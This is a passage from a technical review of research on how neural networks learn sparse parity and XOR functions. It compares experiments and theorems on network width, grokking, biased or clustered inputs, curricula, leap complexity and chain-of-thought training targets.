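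Guo and Barbu also counted how many random starts it took, on average, to reach a training AUC of at least 0.95 with 20 hidden units and 3,000 examples. They reported that this number grew faster than exponentially with the number of inputs, and concluded that learning k = 3, 4 or 5 is impractical with hundreds of irrelevant inputs.

The restart count measures how well the network fits the training data, which a network can also do by memorising. In Guo's runs with 100 inputs, networks fitted all the training data and still failed on the test set. With 3,000 or more inputs, even a linear rule can fit any labels on 3,000 typical points, so the count should eventually fall again. The experiment also used a fixed number of examples, so it does not show how training time would grow if the learner received more data as n increased. With the number of examples fixed, the signal in the gradient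 shrinks as n grows while the sampling error stays the same, and restarting cannot supply the missing information.

Guo and Barbu attribute the failures to local minima, and say the number of minima grows exponentially with the number of irrelevant inputs. Runs from 100 random starts on the same data ended with clearly different losses, but this could also happen if some runs were still on a plateau when training stopped.

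Their remedy was to start with many hidden units and remove most of them. After each pass through the data, the procedure rescales every unit's input weights to norm 1 and moves the scale into its output weight. This leaves the network's output unchanged and makes the units comparable. The procedure then deletes the units with the smallest output weights. Later it also removes inputs, choosing those whose attached weights have the smallest norm. With 15 inputs, a network that shrank from 1,024 units to 128 over 300 passes usually had a better test AUC than one trained on the relevant inputs alone. Starting with many units therefore helped, even though the final network was not especially large.

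### Fresh examples at every step

Barak and colleagues removed the limit on data by drawing new examples at every step. They used +1/-1 inputs with n = 10, 20 and 30 and k = 2, 3 and 4, and tested fifteen network configurations:

- Six were two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 units. Three of them used ReLU and three used the k-th power of the weighted sum.
- Eight had a single unit with an unusual activation function, such as a zigzag or a sine wave, that can represent parity by itself. Half of these also had a trainable output weight.
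- One multiplied k weighted sums together.

They combined these with three loss functions, three distributions of starting weights and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. Every combination learned parity, but the criterion was lenient. A combination passed if, for at least one of four step sizes, at least 5 of 25 runs classified all 8,192 test examples correctly within 100,000 steps.

ReLU networks with k hidden units, the width of the hand-built solution, also passed, but only with batches of at least 16. So very few hidden units can be enough when fresh data are unlimited and some failed runs are acceptable.

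The smaller problems reveal little about generalisation. Ten inputs have only 1,024 possible patterns, which is also the number of examples in the largest batches. Even with 20 inputs, a run of 100,000 steps at that batch size would show the network each pattern about 100 times. With 30 inputs there are about a billion patterns, so a network that succeeds has mostly classified patterns it did not see in training.

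Barak and colleagues found that the number of training steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. They checked this for selected networks with k up to 8, taking the median of 1,000 runs at each setting. The exponent increased for larger n. They suspect that the weights drift before training has used enough examples to identify the relevant inputs, and that this drift changes the gradient being estimated.

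A further test shows that these networks do not carry out Gaussian elimination. With n = 50 and k = 3, a ReLU network of 100 units learned the parity even when 49 percent of the labels were wrong. Elimination fails with that much noise, but a learner that relies on averages only needs more examples, in this case about 2,500 times as many as with correct labels.

### Trading width for examples

Most practical problems come with a fixed dataset. Edelman and colleagues studied this case in about 200,000 training runs, with n from 50 to 300 and k = 3 or 4. They varied the width of a two-layer ReLU network from 10 to 100,000 and the number of examples from 100 to 1,000,000. At each setting they trained 50 networks for up to 100,000 steps with batches of 32. They counted a run as successful if its error on 10,000 test examples fell to 10 percent or less.

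Wider networks succeeded with fewer examples. At many dataset sizes, the success rate rose from 0 to 100 percent as width increased, and greater width never lowered it by more than chance would explain. The largest reported drop, from 98 to 96 percent, occurred when networks learned the parity of 4 of 100 inputs from 2,000 examples. A fixed kernel would need on the order of 3.9 million examples for that problem, although about 22 can be enough to identify the relevant inputs.

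In some settings, networks succeeded with a moderate number of examples, failed with more, and succeeded again with many more. The failures depended on the strength of weight decay and disappeared in wide enough networks. The failures resemble the difficult middle range that Guo and Barbu found, but Edelman and colleagues do not explain them.

Edelman and colleagues tested two kinds of starting weights. In the usual random start, every unit has a small weight on every input. In the sparse start, each unit has nonzero weights on only two randomly chosen inputs. Wider networks did better with both, but the sparse start needed less data and fewer steps in wide networks, and it worked for some values of n at which the usual start failed.

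The four-input parity y = a·b·c·d shows why this helps. Suppose a unit starts with weight 1 on a and b and tiny weights on all other inputs. When a and b are equal, the two large weights determine whether the unit is on. When they differ, the large weights cancel and the tiny ones determine it. In that case a·b = -1, so the label is -c·d. For this unit, half of the examples therefore reduce to a two-input parity. It can detect c and d after about n examples, whereas a unit with equal weights on every input needs about n³.

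Such units are rare. With n = 100, two inputs chosen at random are both among the four relevant ones with probability 1/825. A network of 100 units probably has no such unit, but one of 10,000 has about twelve. All units train at the same time, so a wide network searches many pairs in parallel.

The corresponding theorem covers even k and units that start on an even number s < k of inputs. With about (n/k)^s units and (n/k)^(k-s-1) examples, one gradient step produces a group of units that approximately computes the parity. Compared with a dense start, the number of units rises by a factor of about n^s and the number of examples falls by the same factor. The theorem does not prove that further training would select this group and suppress the rest of the network. Edelman and colleagues also proved the trade-off for starts on more than k inputs, and that result does cover training to a low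 test loss on a fixed dataset, but again only for even k.

Researchers trained a network of 100 hidden units on parity with n = 50 and k = 5, then tested whether some units had lucky starting weights. They kept the five units with the largest weights after training, reset them to their starting weights, and trained them alone. These five learned quickly, while most groups of five with new random weights did not. Fewer than one unit in 100 would start with both of its weights on relevant inputs, so the five cannot all have started that way. A unit with one weight on a relevant input may also have an advantage.

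Extra width helps more on a fixed dataset than when fresh examples keep arriving. With fresh examples, even a unit with a weak signal eventually detects the relevant inputs, so extra units save little time. This explains why Barak and colleagues found that training times level off as networks get wider. On a fixed dataset, repeated passes do not reduce the sampling error, so a unit whose signal is smaller than that error may never detect the relevant inputs. A wider network is more likely to contain a unit whose random initial weights give it a strong enough signal.

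### Delayed generalisation

A network trained on a fixed dataset may fit every training example while its test error stays near chance, and learn the parity only much later. This delayed generalization is called grokking.

Barak and colleagues produced grokking in a ReLU network of 100 units by changing only the number of examples. Training and test error fell together when data was plentiful, the network never generalised when there was too little, and grokking appeared in between. Edelman and colleagues also found grokking at the edge of what was learnable, where training on a smaller dataset took many more steps.

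In the experiments of Barak and colleagues, stronger weight decay allowed the network to generalise from fewer examples, but too much prevented it from learning at all. A plausible explanation is that weight decay favours solutions that fit the data with small weights. The hinge loss they used has zero gradient once the network classifies every training example with a sufficient margin. Weight decay then shrinks the weights until some examples fall below that margin and the gradient is no longer zero. The parity solution needs large weights on only k inputs, however many examples there are, while memorising more examples generally takes larger weights. *A Tale of Two Circuits* studies the same process as a competition between a dense and a sparse subnetwork.

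Researchers disagree about what happens in the hidden layer during the delay. According to one influential account, the network at first behaves like a kernel method, with nearly fixed features, and only later starts to learn features. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this account in *Two Speeds of Learning*, using parity with n = 40 and k = 3 and two algebraic tasks. They measured the hidden features separately from the output weights. In one test, they refitted the output weights. If accuracy improves, the features already contain information that the network was not using. In another, they projected the features onto random subspaces to find how few dimensions still separate the labels.

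Chou and colleagues found that the features improved gradually from early in training, well before test accuracy jumped. The output weights adapted faster and fitted the training examples before the features were good enough to generalise. Barak and colleagues likewise saw the weights move steadily during the plateau. The order makes sense for parity, since fixed features cannot generalise from a small sample and the hidden layer must change before test accuracy can rise. A flat test error is therefore weak evidence that a network has stopped learning, and an experiment that ends when training error reaches zero can record a failure too early.

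### Does extra width stop helping?

Guo and Barbu found that test AUC quickly reached its best value as width increased and then stopped improving, while training AUC continued up to 1. They concluded that extra units lead to overfitting. Edelman and colleagues found that width helped throughout their grid. The experiments differ in nearly every other respect as well:

| | Guo and Barbu | Edelman and colleagues |
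|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Continuous, between -1 and 1 | +1 or -1 |
| Relevant inputs (k) | 3 to 5 | 3 and 4 |
| Width | Mostly up to about 500 | 10 to 100,000 |
| Optimiser | Adam, step size 0.001 | SGD, step size 0.1 |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Measure | Best test AUC of ten starts | Share of 50 runs with at most 10 percent error |

Plotting the best result instead of the success rate per run could hide most of the benefit of wider networks. Suppose extra width raises each run's chance of success from 30 to 100 percent. At the smaller width, at least one of ten runs would already succeed 97 percent of the time, so a graph of the best result would look almost flat. Guo and Barbu observed that wide networks found good solutions more often.

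The range of widths tested also matters. In Guo's experiments with 3,000 examples, test AUC was good with 16 units for k = 3, 32 for k = 4 and 128 for k = 5. Even if AUC plateaus between those widths and a few hundred units, it could still improve at 10,000, where a network is more likely to contain a lucky unit.

Regularisation is another likely cause. Edelman and colleagues used weight decay that removes 0.1 percent of every weight at each step, so a weight that the gradient does not maintain loses almost two thirds of its size in 1,000 steps. Guo and Barbu used a penalty a hundred times smaller, but Adam rescales it, so the two are hard to compare directly. Guo also tried dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training. Dropout reduced overfitting for k = 3 but made hardly any difference for k = 5. Regularisation can therefore change the outcome, but no experiment has shown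 that stronger weight decay would remove the plateau.

Training length may explain little of the difference, because the networks made similar numbers of passes through the data. With 3,000 examples, 100,000 batches of 32 are about 1,070 passes, and Guo's comparisons of random starts ran for 1,000. But the step sizes and optimisers differ, so two networks may not make equal progress in the same number of passes.

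Continuous inputs make the task harder because an input close to zero has little effect on a hidden unit but still determines the sign of the label. When there are many inputs, a rough calculation of the first gradient shows that each relevant input multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by 0.87. The learner then needs about (4/3)^k times as many examples, or 2.4 times as many for k = 3 and 4.2 times for k = 5. This increase is moderate, and nothing in the calculation suggests that it would cancel the benefit of more units.

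Edelman and colleagues provide the stronger evidence on width, because their results cover a much larger range and count every run. However, they tuned the step size and weight decay on networks of 10,000 units and used the same values at every width. This biases the comparison, since narrow networks might do better with other settings. Guo and Barbu's plateau shows that extra units do not automatically help under their training method, but it does not show that width causes the overfitting. To separate the explanations, someone would have to train networks of up to 100,000 units on the continuous task, vary the weight decay independently of the width, and report how often single runs succeed.

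## What changes when the inputs are not uniform and independent?

Parity is hard for gradient descent because different parities are uncorrelated, which is true only when the inputs are uniform and independent. The difficulty therefore depends on both the label function and the input distribution. Under a different distribution, each relevant input can be correlated with the label by itself, or the learner may be able to identify the relevant inputs without any labels.

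### Biased inputs

Suppose the inputs are still independent but each has mean μ, so that it equals +1 with probability (1 + μ)/2. The covariance of an input with the label y = x1·…·xk is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The label's average is μ^k. Multiplying the label by a relevant input leaves a product of k - 1 inputs, whose average is μ^(k-1), so the covariance is

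μ^(k-1) - μ·μ^k = μ^(k-1)·(1 - μ²).

For an irrelevant input, the average of its product with the parity label is μ·μ^k, so their covariance is zero. When k is at least 2, a relevant input has zero covariance with the label only if μ = 0 or the inputs are constant.

With μ = 0.5 and k = 3, each input is +1 three quarters of the time, and the covariance between a relevant input and the label is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. An estimate from 500 examples has a standard error of about 0.04, which is usually small enough to pick out the three relevant inputs among 50. The number of examples needed grows only as log n. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) notes that this method also works with noisy labels. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, the covariance falls to 0.15.

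For a fixed μ, the covariance shrinks exponentially as k grows. With μ = 0.5 and k = 20, it is about one in 700,000. A stronger bias increases the covariance up to a maximum at μ = √((k - 1)/(k + 1)). For k = 20, the maximum is 0.037, at μ = 0.95.

Subtracting the mean from every input, a common preprocessing step, does not remove the signal. Writing xi = 0.5 + zi, where zi has mean zero, turns the three-input parity into

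0.125 + 0.25·(z1 + z2 + z3) + 0.5·(z1·z2 + z1·z3 + z2·z3) + z1·z2·z3.

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) describes this as turning a single product into a staircase, a label whose higher-order terms build on its lower-order ones.

### Training on biased inputs first

Finding the relevant inputs is only part of learning parity. When Cornacchia and Mossel trained ReLU networks on strongly biased inputs, the training loss fell to zero, but the networks still made errors on uniform inputs. If each of 100 inputs is +1 with probability 39/40, a training example has 2.5 inputs equal to -1 on average, while a uniform example has about 50. The training data therefore contains almost nothing like a uniform example.

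Their remedy is a curriculum in which the network trains on biased inputs until it converges and then on uniform ones. With a starting probability of 39/40, a two-layer ReLU network of 100 units learned the parity of 20 out of 100 inputs in 16,000 epochs. Without the first stage, it was still at chance after 25,000. There are about 5 × 10^20 possible sets of 20 inputs, far too many to search. The error on uniform inputs stayed at 50 percent throughout the first stage, much like the plateau in ordinary parity training, and fell quickly after the switch.

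The covariance formula explains which input biases help training. For the parity of 10 out of 100 inputs, training took more than 100,000 steps when the probability of +1 was near one half, and also when it was 0.001 or 0.999. At 0.001 and 0.999, the inputs hardly vary, and the covariance has a magnitude of only about 0.004.

For even k, Cornacchia and Mossel prove that a two-layer ReLU network with about k units can learn parity this way in roughly n³·k⁸ operations, so the exponent no longer depends on k. They analyze training one layer at a time with an unusual loss, which subtracts the average label and the average output. With the more common hinge loss, their bound rises to n¹⁹.

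The curriculum works because the same inputs are relevant in both stages. Cornacchia and Mossel also construct a labeling rule that uses the parity of one set of inputs when few inputs are +1 and the parity of a different set when many are. Biased examples then give no information about the second set. They prove that for any curriculum with a bounded number of stages, noisy gradient descent fails to learn some rule of this kind.

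### The same data in a different order

A practitioner with a fixed dataset cannot request biased examples. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) therefore compares two ways of using the same data. In its datasets, a fraction ρ of the examples are sparse, with few inputs equal to -1, and the rest are uniform. The curriculum trains first on the sparse examples, which are identified by counting the -1s, and then on the whole dataset. This selection does not require knowing which inputs are relevant.

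With n = 100 and μ = 0.98, a sparse example has one input equal to -1 on average, and a label of -1 almost always means that this input is relevant. Such examples are easy to learn from, but if they make up 1 percent of the data, a random batch of 64 often contains none, and the gradient then comes only from the uniform examples.

Abbe and colleagues tested this on the parity of 5 out of 100 inputs, using a network with four hidden layers. The curriculum saved the most examples when ρ was 0.01. For very small ρ, standard training needed a million examples, as many as it needed for entirely uniform inputs. When ρ was 0.5, the curriculum hurt training, because random batches already contained plenty of sparse examples. It made no difference when μ was 0.02, because the sparse examples were then nearly uniform.

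They also prove that the curriculum can reduce the number of training steps needed. With it, a two-layer ReLU network learns parity for any constant k in about n steps, up to logarithmic factors. Without it, noisy gradient descent on any fully connected network of similar size fails to learn parity in that many steps if k is at least 6 and ρ is smaller than about n^-3. This failure result also assumes batches of at least 1/ρ² examples. For n = 100, that means batches of at least 10^12 examples, ignoring constants, so the experiments are better evidence that order matters in practice.

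### Relevant inputs that agree

The input distribution can also reveal a parity when each input is balanced. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) use a parity of k inputs, with k odd, and draw half of the examples uniformly. In the other half, the k relevant inputs are either all +1 or all -1, with equal probability, and the irrelevant ones remain uniform. Every input still has mean zero, but the relevant inputs are correlated with one another.

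Because k is odd, the label in the second half equals the value that the relevant inputs share. Over the whole distribution, each relevant input therefore has a correlation of 1/2 with the label and predicts it with 75 percent accuracy. In the first gradient step, the second half of the data has a large effect on the relevant weights. It does not affect the irrelevant weights of units whose starting weights on the relevant inputs add up to zero, because the gradient contributions from the all +1 and all -1 patterns cancel.

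The uniform half keeps the task hard for fixed features. With D features and weights of norm at most R, the hinge loss for some parity stays above one quarter unless D·R² is at least 4^k/8. This threshold is more than 10^11 for k = 20 but only 8 for k = 3, so the bound is weak for small k. A two-layer network trained by gradient descent reaches a small error with a width polynomial in k. But the proof uses exact gradients and requires k to be at most about n^(1/10), where n is the number of inputs. Ignoring constants, k = 7 would require about 280 million inputs.

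Daniely and Malach also trained models to decide whether the sum of the handwritten digits in an image strip is even or odd. With one digit, a ReLU network of 512 units and several fixed-feature models performed about equally well. With three digits, the network reached almost 80 percent accuracy and the others barely beat chance. This supports their claim about fixed features, but it does not test their explanation of how the network learns, because the digits in a strip are chosen at random and are not all odd or all even more often than chance would produce.

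### Many noisy copies of a few bits

Real inputs are often redundant. For example, neighbouring pixels have similar values, and the expression levels of many genes rise and fall together. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, which Cornacchia and Massoulié published in May 2026, models this with a few latent (unobserved) bits. These bits are uniform and independent, and the label can be any function of them. The n visible inputs form one cluster per latent bit, and each input equals its cluster's bit multiplied by independent noise.

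The main theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The number of latent bits stays fixed as n grows.
- Every cluster carries at least a constant share of the total signal, which is the sum of the squared means of the noise factors.
- The total signal grows in proportion to n, so additional inputs keep adding information.

Under these assumptions, a two-layer network learns the label from a number of examples that grows only as a power of log n. Training takes one gradient step on the hidden layer and then fits the output weights. With N latent bits, the hidden layer has about 2^N units, and its activation must be a polynomial of degree at least 2^N (8 for three bits).

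A second theorem covers ReLU units when the inputs are copies of the latent bits, each flipped with probability δ, and all clusters have the same size. It allows δ to approach 1/2 as n grows, but it assumes that every hidden weight starts at the same value and that the label meets a condition, which three-bit parity does not. The first gradient for three-bit parity is zero because of the same cancellation that occurs for odd k on uniform inputs.

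The synthetic experiments therefore go beyond both theorems. They use a ReLU network of 1,000 units to learn the parity of three latent bits. The weights start at random values, and both layers are trained together on fresh examples. At δ = 0.2, the number of examples needed to bring the test loss below 0.05 was roughly constant once n was large enough. With n fixed at 300, that number rose as δ increased from 0.05 to 0.3. Results were similar when Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance replaced the random flips.

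With 300 inputs and δ = 0.2, each latent bit has 100 copies, and a majority vote among them is wrong less than once in ten million examples. The task is then close to three-input parity with no irrelevant inputs, which has only eight patterns. Grouping the inputs by their pairwise correlations requires no labels and, by the paper's calculation, about log n/(1 - 2δ)^4 examples, which is comparable to the number the network needs. The experiment shows that gradient descent can exploit redundancy without a separate clustering step, but it does not test the search for a few relevant inputs among many irrelevant ones.

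The last experiment uses gene-expression measurements from a public dataset, GSE96583, with about 11,990 cells and 10,500 genes after filtering. The correlations between genes show the same block pattern as in the model. Cornacchia and Massoulié trained a ReLU network with 128 units to classify each cell as a B cell, a monocyte, or a T or natural killer cell. They varied the number of training cells and the number of input genes, choosing the most variable genes without using the labels. With 200 or more genes, the curves of accuracy against number of training cells nearly coincided, so adding genes did not increase the number of cells needed to reach a given accuracy.

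Cell type is not a parity, though, and the three classes are already well separated in a two-dimensional plot of the data. The experiment supports the prediction about redundant inputs but gives no evidence that the network learned an interaction between genes.

### XOR between clusters

When XOR labels apply to clouds of points around four centres, the difficulty depends on how far apart the clouds are. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Random Feature Amplification*, place the centres at distance 1 from the origin, and a typical point lies much closer than that to its own centre. They train only the hidden layer of a two-layer ReLU network and stop early. The network's test error exceeds the share of wrong labels by at most about 1/√m, where m is the number of examples. Neither this bound nor the required width grows with n, though n must be large enough to meet a mild condition.

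In Boolean XOR, by contrast, the two relevant inputs account for only 2/n of an example's squared length, or 4 percent when n = 50. Frei and colleagues attribute the difference in the number of examples needed to this ratio. Their clusters also vary far more along the two relevant directions than along any other, so a standard analysis of the unlabelled points would find those directions, whereas unlabelled uniform inputs give no information about which inputs are relevant.

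The cluster task shows how a network can learn despite wrong labels, even when an adversary chooses them. A hidden unit starts with a correlation of about 1/√n with one of the centres, and a single gradient step raises this to a constant. Later steps strengthen the useful units. The final network gives every training point its true label, including the mislabelled ones.

Xu and colleagues study the same arrangement with weaker signals, and their network memorises the wrong labels before it generalises. Their cluster centres lie between n^(1/4) and n^(1/2) from the origin, and the noise has length n^(1/2). For n = 10,000, the centres are between 10 and 100 units from the origin and the noise has length 100. Whether a network ignores or memorises wrong labels can therefore depend on how far apart the clusters are, even when the label rule is the same.

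### XOR without a margin

With Boolean inputs, every example is also the same distance, called the margin, from the boundary between the classes. With Gaussian inputs and a label given by the sign of x1·x2, the margin is zero, and about 15 percent of examples lie within 0.1 of the boundary.

Glasgow's proof for Boolean XOR relies on a margin between the inputs and the decision boundary. Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, extend the proof to Gaussian inputs, again training both layers of a ReLU network together on fresh batches. Individual units grow at different rates, so Braun and Imaizumi track four blocks of units, one for each useful direction, and prove that the blocks stay nearly equal in strength. About n examples are still enough, up to logarithmic factors.

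But the guarantee is much weaker than for Boolean inputs. As the network's output grows, examples far from the boundary stop contributing much to the gradient, so the growth slows. The bound on the final loss is proportional to 1/√(log log n). Halving the bound from its value at n = 1,000,000 would take an n with nearly 16,000 digits. More usefully, the network almost certainly classifies any point correctly if it lies more than a fixed distance from the boundary. In a simulation with 600 inputs and 400 units, the only misclassified points were extremely close to the boundary.

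Flipping 5 percent of the labels noticeably reduced test performance in these simulations, although it moved the learned boundary only slightly. Frei and colleagues proved that networks can tolerate wrong labels when the data form compact clusters, but these simulations suggest that this tolerance may not extend to data without a margin.

### Are uniform inputs too hard a test?

Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, argue that "high-complexity cases are rare". They shift the mean of each of the n inputs by a random amount and prove that a two-layer ReLU network can then learn any label that depends on a few inputs from about n² examples. Learning the parity of k inputs requires n^(k-1) examples when the inputs are uniform, so the shift brings no improvement for k = 3 but reduces the requirement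 from n^9 to about n² for k = 10. They suggest that, because nature is noisy, such shifts may partly explain why gradient methods work so well in practice.

The amount of bias needed to make parity easier depends on n. When μ is small, finding the relevant inputs through their covariance takes about 1/μ^(2(k-1)) examples. This is less than n^(k-1) only if μ exceeds about 1/√n, which is 0.14 for 50 inputs but 0.01 for 10,000. If each input is +1 in 55 percent of examples, the bias hardly matters with 50 inputs but makes parity far easier with 10,000. Few real datasets with that many inputs are balanced to within one percentage point. The objection is therefore sound as a warning against using n^(k-1) to predict how much data a real interaction requires.

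The reliance on uniform inputs is a weaker objection to parity as a test of learning methods. For uniform inputs, measured results can be compared with theoretical results on how many examples a fixed kernel needs and how many are enough to determine the answer. Biased inputs make that comparison less clear, because simple methods then gain partial information. With μ = 0.5 and k = 3, a rule that predicts +1 only when all three relevant inputs are +1 is right 86 percent of the time. This rule is a linear threshold, and no linear threshold is right more than 75 percent of the time on uniform inputs.

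An experimenter who trains on realistic data can still measure accuracy on uniform inputs, the test that revealed the errors of Cornacchia and Mossel's networks.

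## What changes when simpler features also carry information about the label?

When a label is a pure parity, single inputs and small groups of them carry no information about it. Many labels combine an interaction with something simpler. A simpler term that shares inputs with the interaction can help a network learn the rest of the interaction, but the network may fail to learn the interaction if a simpler feature merely correlates with the label.

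### Learning one input at a time

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two labels on n uniform inputs:

- y = x1·x2·x3
- y = x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3

The second label is a staircase, because each term extends the previous one by one input. Its values are ±1 and ±3, so the network predicts a number rather than a class. Both labels depend on the same three inputs and contain the same third-order term, and a fixed-feature method needs about n³ examples to learn either one.

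A network that can change its hidden units learns the staircase much faster. Since x1 correlates with the label by itself, the hidden units' weights on x1 start growing at once. Once a ReLU unit's weight on x1 is large and positive, the unit is on mainly when x1 = +1. For those examples the label equals 1 + x2 + x2·x3, so x2 correlates with it, although it does not over the whole dataset. Once the unit also has a large positive weight on x2, it responds most strongly when x1 and x2 are both +1. The label is then 2 + x3, so x3 correlates with it too.

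For smooth units the same order appears in the equations. Near zero, and leaving out constants, the three weights grow at these rates:

| Weight | Staircase | Pure parity |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | 1 | w2·w3 |
| w2 | w1 | w1·w3 |
| w3 | w1·w2 | w1·w2 |

On the staircase, weights that start at zero grow as t, t²/2 and t⁴/8, where t is the training time. On pure parity, they stay at zero. If the parity weights start at 1/√n instead, where n is the number of inputs, each grows at a rate of only 1/n, so the signal weakens as irrelevant inputs are added.

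A label has the merged-staircase property if we can order its Fourier terms so that each contains at most one input that no earlier term contains. The label x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x1·x2·x3·x4 has this property because the single inputs can come first, and the product then adds no new inputs. The label x1 + x1·x2·x3 does not, because even with x1 first, the second term adds two new inputs.

Abbe and colleagues prove that the property is necessary for a two-layer network to learn from a number of fresh examples proportional to n, under their assumptions about step sizes and starting weights. In x1 + x1·x2·x3, for instance, w2 can grow only if w3 is nonzero, and w3 can grow only if w2 is nonzero. With very many inputs, both start so close to zero that neither grows much in the available time.

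The property is also sufficient for almost every choice of coefficients. The exceptions come from symmetry. For example, swapping x1 with x2 and x3 with x4 leaves x1 + x2 + x1·x3 + x2·x4 unchanged, so training treats the members of each pair identically and cannot learn that x3 is multiplied by x1 rather than x2. The plain staircase has no such exceptions. However, the general proof covers a setup far from ordinary practice. The network is trained one layer at a time, and the main version of the proof uses a polynomial activation whose degree is about 17 million for three relevant inputs.

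### The leap

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, replace this yes-or-no property with a number called the leap. A label's leap is the smallest L for which we can order its terms so that each adds at most L new inputs. They conjecture that, when the number of relevant inputs is fixed, online training with one example per step takes about n^max(L-1, 1) examples, up to logarithmic factors.

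| Label | Leap | Fixed features | Online training |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1·x2·x3 | 3 | n³ | n² |
| x1 + x1·x2·x3 | 2 | n³ | n |
| x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 | 1 | n³ | n |

For n = 1,000, ignoring constants, a fixed-feature method needs a billion examples for any of these labels. A trained network needs a million for pure parity and a thousand for the staircase. The middle row is consistent with the 2022 theorem because a leap of 2 requires a logarithmic factor, which the theorem does not allow. The factor is needed because the weights take time to grow from their small starting values, as in Glasgow's analysis of XOR.

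Lower-order terms can make a high-order parity much faster to learn. Abbe and colleagues trained both layers of a network with 300 units on n = 100 inputs. The label was the sum of x1 and the parities of the first 5, 9 and 14 inputs, which gives leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. The error fell in four stages, separated by plateaus that lasted roughly n, n³, n³ and n⁴ steps. The longest plateau is about 10^8 steps. By the same formula, the parity of 14 inputs alone would take 10^26 steps.

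The conjecture is only partly proved. Abbe and colleagues prove a version for Gaussian inputs and nested terms, using smooth units, training one layer at a time and adding a step that keeps the weights bounded. For +1/-1 inputs, they give a matching lower bound for learners that use only correlations with the label. They also conjecture that repeated passes over a fixed dataset reduce the requirement to n^max(L/2, 1). This is why later papers quote two figures for parity, n^(k-1) with fresh examples and n^(k/2) with reused ones.

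A small leap does not guarantee easy learning. The leap treats all nonzero terms alike, however small, but detecting a correlation of 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples. With 50 inputs, that is more than the n² = 2,500 for pure three-input parity, so a term that weak would not help. Learning can also be hard when many inputs are relevant. If a label contains every relevant input as a separate term plus the parity of many of them, its leap is 1. The single terms quickly reveal which inputs matter, but Abbe and colleagues note that fitting the large parity may still be hard.

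For classification, *Complexity Matters* takes the sign of the staircase sum. With three inputs the result is

(x1 + x1·x2 - x1·x3 + x1·x2·x3)/2,

which still has leap 1. The rule "2·x1 + x2 - x3 is greater than 1" gives the right class for seven of the eight patterns. A network can therefore score 87.5 percent on this label without a useful hidden layer, compared with at most 75 percent on three-input parity.

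### Partial parities as extra targets

Training can also use the lower-order steps as targets in addition to the label. Most work on this uses transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence as input and can output intermediate results, called a chain of thought, before its answer.

In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) arrange the relevant inputs in a tree. Each product in the first level multiplies two inputs, each product in later levels multiplies two products from the level below, and the top product is the full parity. With 32 relevant inputs there are 31 products, and the model trains on all of them instead of only the full parity.

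Every target is then an XOR of two earlier values. With n = 64, even the last target has only 4,371 possible pairs among the 94 earlier values, compared with 1.8 × 10^18 possible sets of 32 inputs. One average per pair is enough to identify the right one, because the product of the target and both members of the pair is always 1 for the right pair but averages close to zero for a wrong pair.

Kim and Suzuki's main theorem is that one gradient step on slightly more than n² examples is enough to learn any parity this way. It assumes teacher forcing, meaning that during training the model receives the correct earlier values instead of its own predictions. Without teacher forcing, errors early in the chain corrupt all the later values. Kim and Suzuki solve this with a filter that blocks each level until the level below gives informative outputs. Learning then takes log2 k steps, or five when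 k = 32.

They tested four training methods on 100,000 examples with n = 64. For k = 32 the results were:

- With only the final answer as a target, the error stayed at chance, and using several layers did not help.
- With intermediate targets but neither teacher forcing nor the filter, the model learned some of the early steps, but its final answers stayed at chance.
- With teacher forcing, it learned the parity.
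- With the filter instead of teacher forcing, it also learned the parity, one level at a time.

The experiment is better evidence of a practical difference than the theory is. Kim and Suzuki also prove that learning from the final answer alone is hard, but their bound is weak for realistic amounts of data. With n^12 examples, it shows that learning takes more than about n^(1/4) steps, which is roughly three steps for n = 64, ignoring constants. It rules out every polynomial number of steps only when there are exponentially many examples. The bound also assumes, like the earlier statistical query bounds, that the errors in the gradients are chosen to hide the target.

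The comparison with a two-layer ReLU network is also limited because Kim and Suzuki's transformer contains a fixed function that turns the average of two +1/-1 values into their product. XOR is therefore built in, and training only has to find which positions to combine. Preparing the intermediate targets also requires knowing the relevant inputs in advance. The experiment shows that these targets make it easy to find the right positions, but not that the network learns to represent an interaction.

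The order of the steps also affects how many examples are needed. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) trained transformers on parities of k out of 100 inputs, with k up to 90 and partial parities as steps. It reports that the number of examples needed hardly depended on k when every example used the same order, but grew roughly in proportion to k when each example used a random order.

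Intermediate steps can help a model learn parity even if it doesn't write them out. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), models trained with a written chain of steps were always right on parities of 8 to 256 inputs, but fell to chance when the experimenters erased the chain. Models that wrote no chain but were trained to predict the running partial results solved parity in 15 of 18 runs. On a related task with 16 to 64 inputs, where the sign of the answer is a parity, models trained only on the final answer were still at chance after 120,000 training steps.

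Removing the chain of thought gradually can work where erasing it all at once fails. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves this for a one-layer transformer, again with a parity function built in. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves it for log2 k layers, using slightly more than n² examples at each stage. In both cases, the trained model outputs the parity directly, which it could not feasibly have learned to do from final answers alone.

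### A shortcut can suppress XOR

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar study a simpler feature that is not part of the interaction. The label is -x1·x2, which is XOR with the classes swapped. A third input, x3, equals the label in a fraction 1 - λ of the examples and the opposite of the label in the rest. All other inputs are random. With λ = 0.1, a network that copies x3 is right 90 percent of the time, although the label depends only on x1 and x2.

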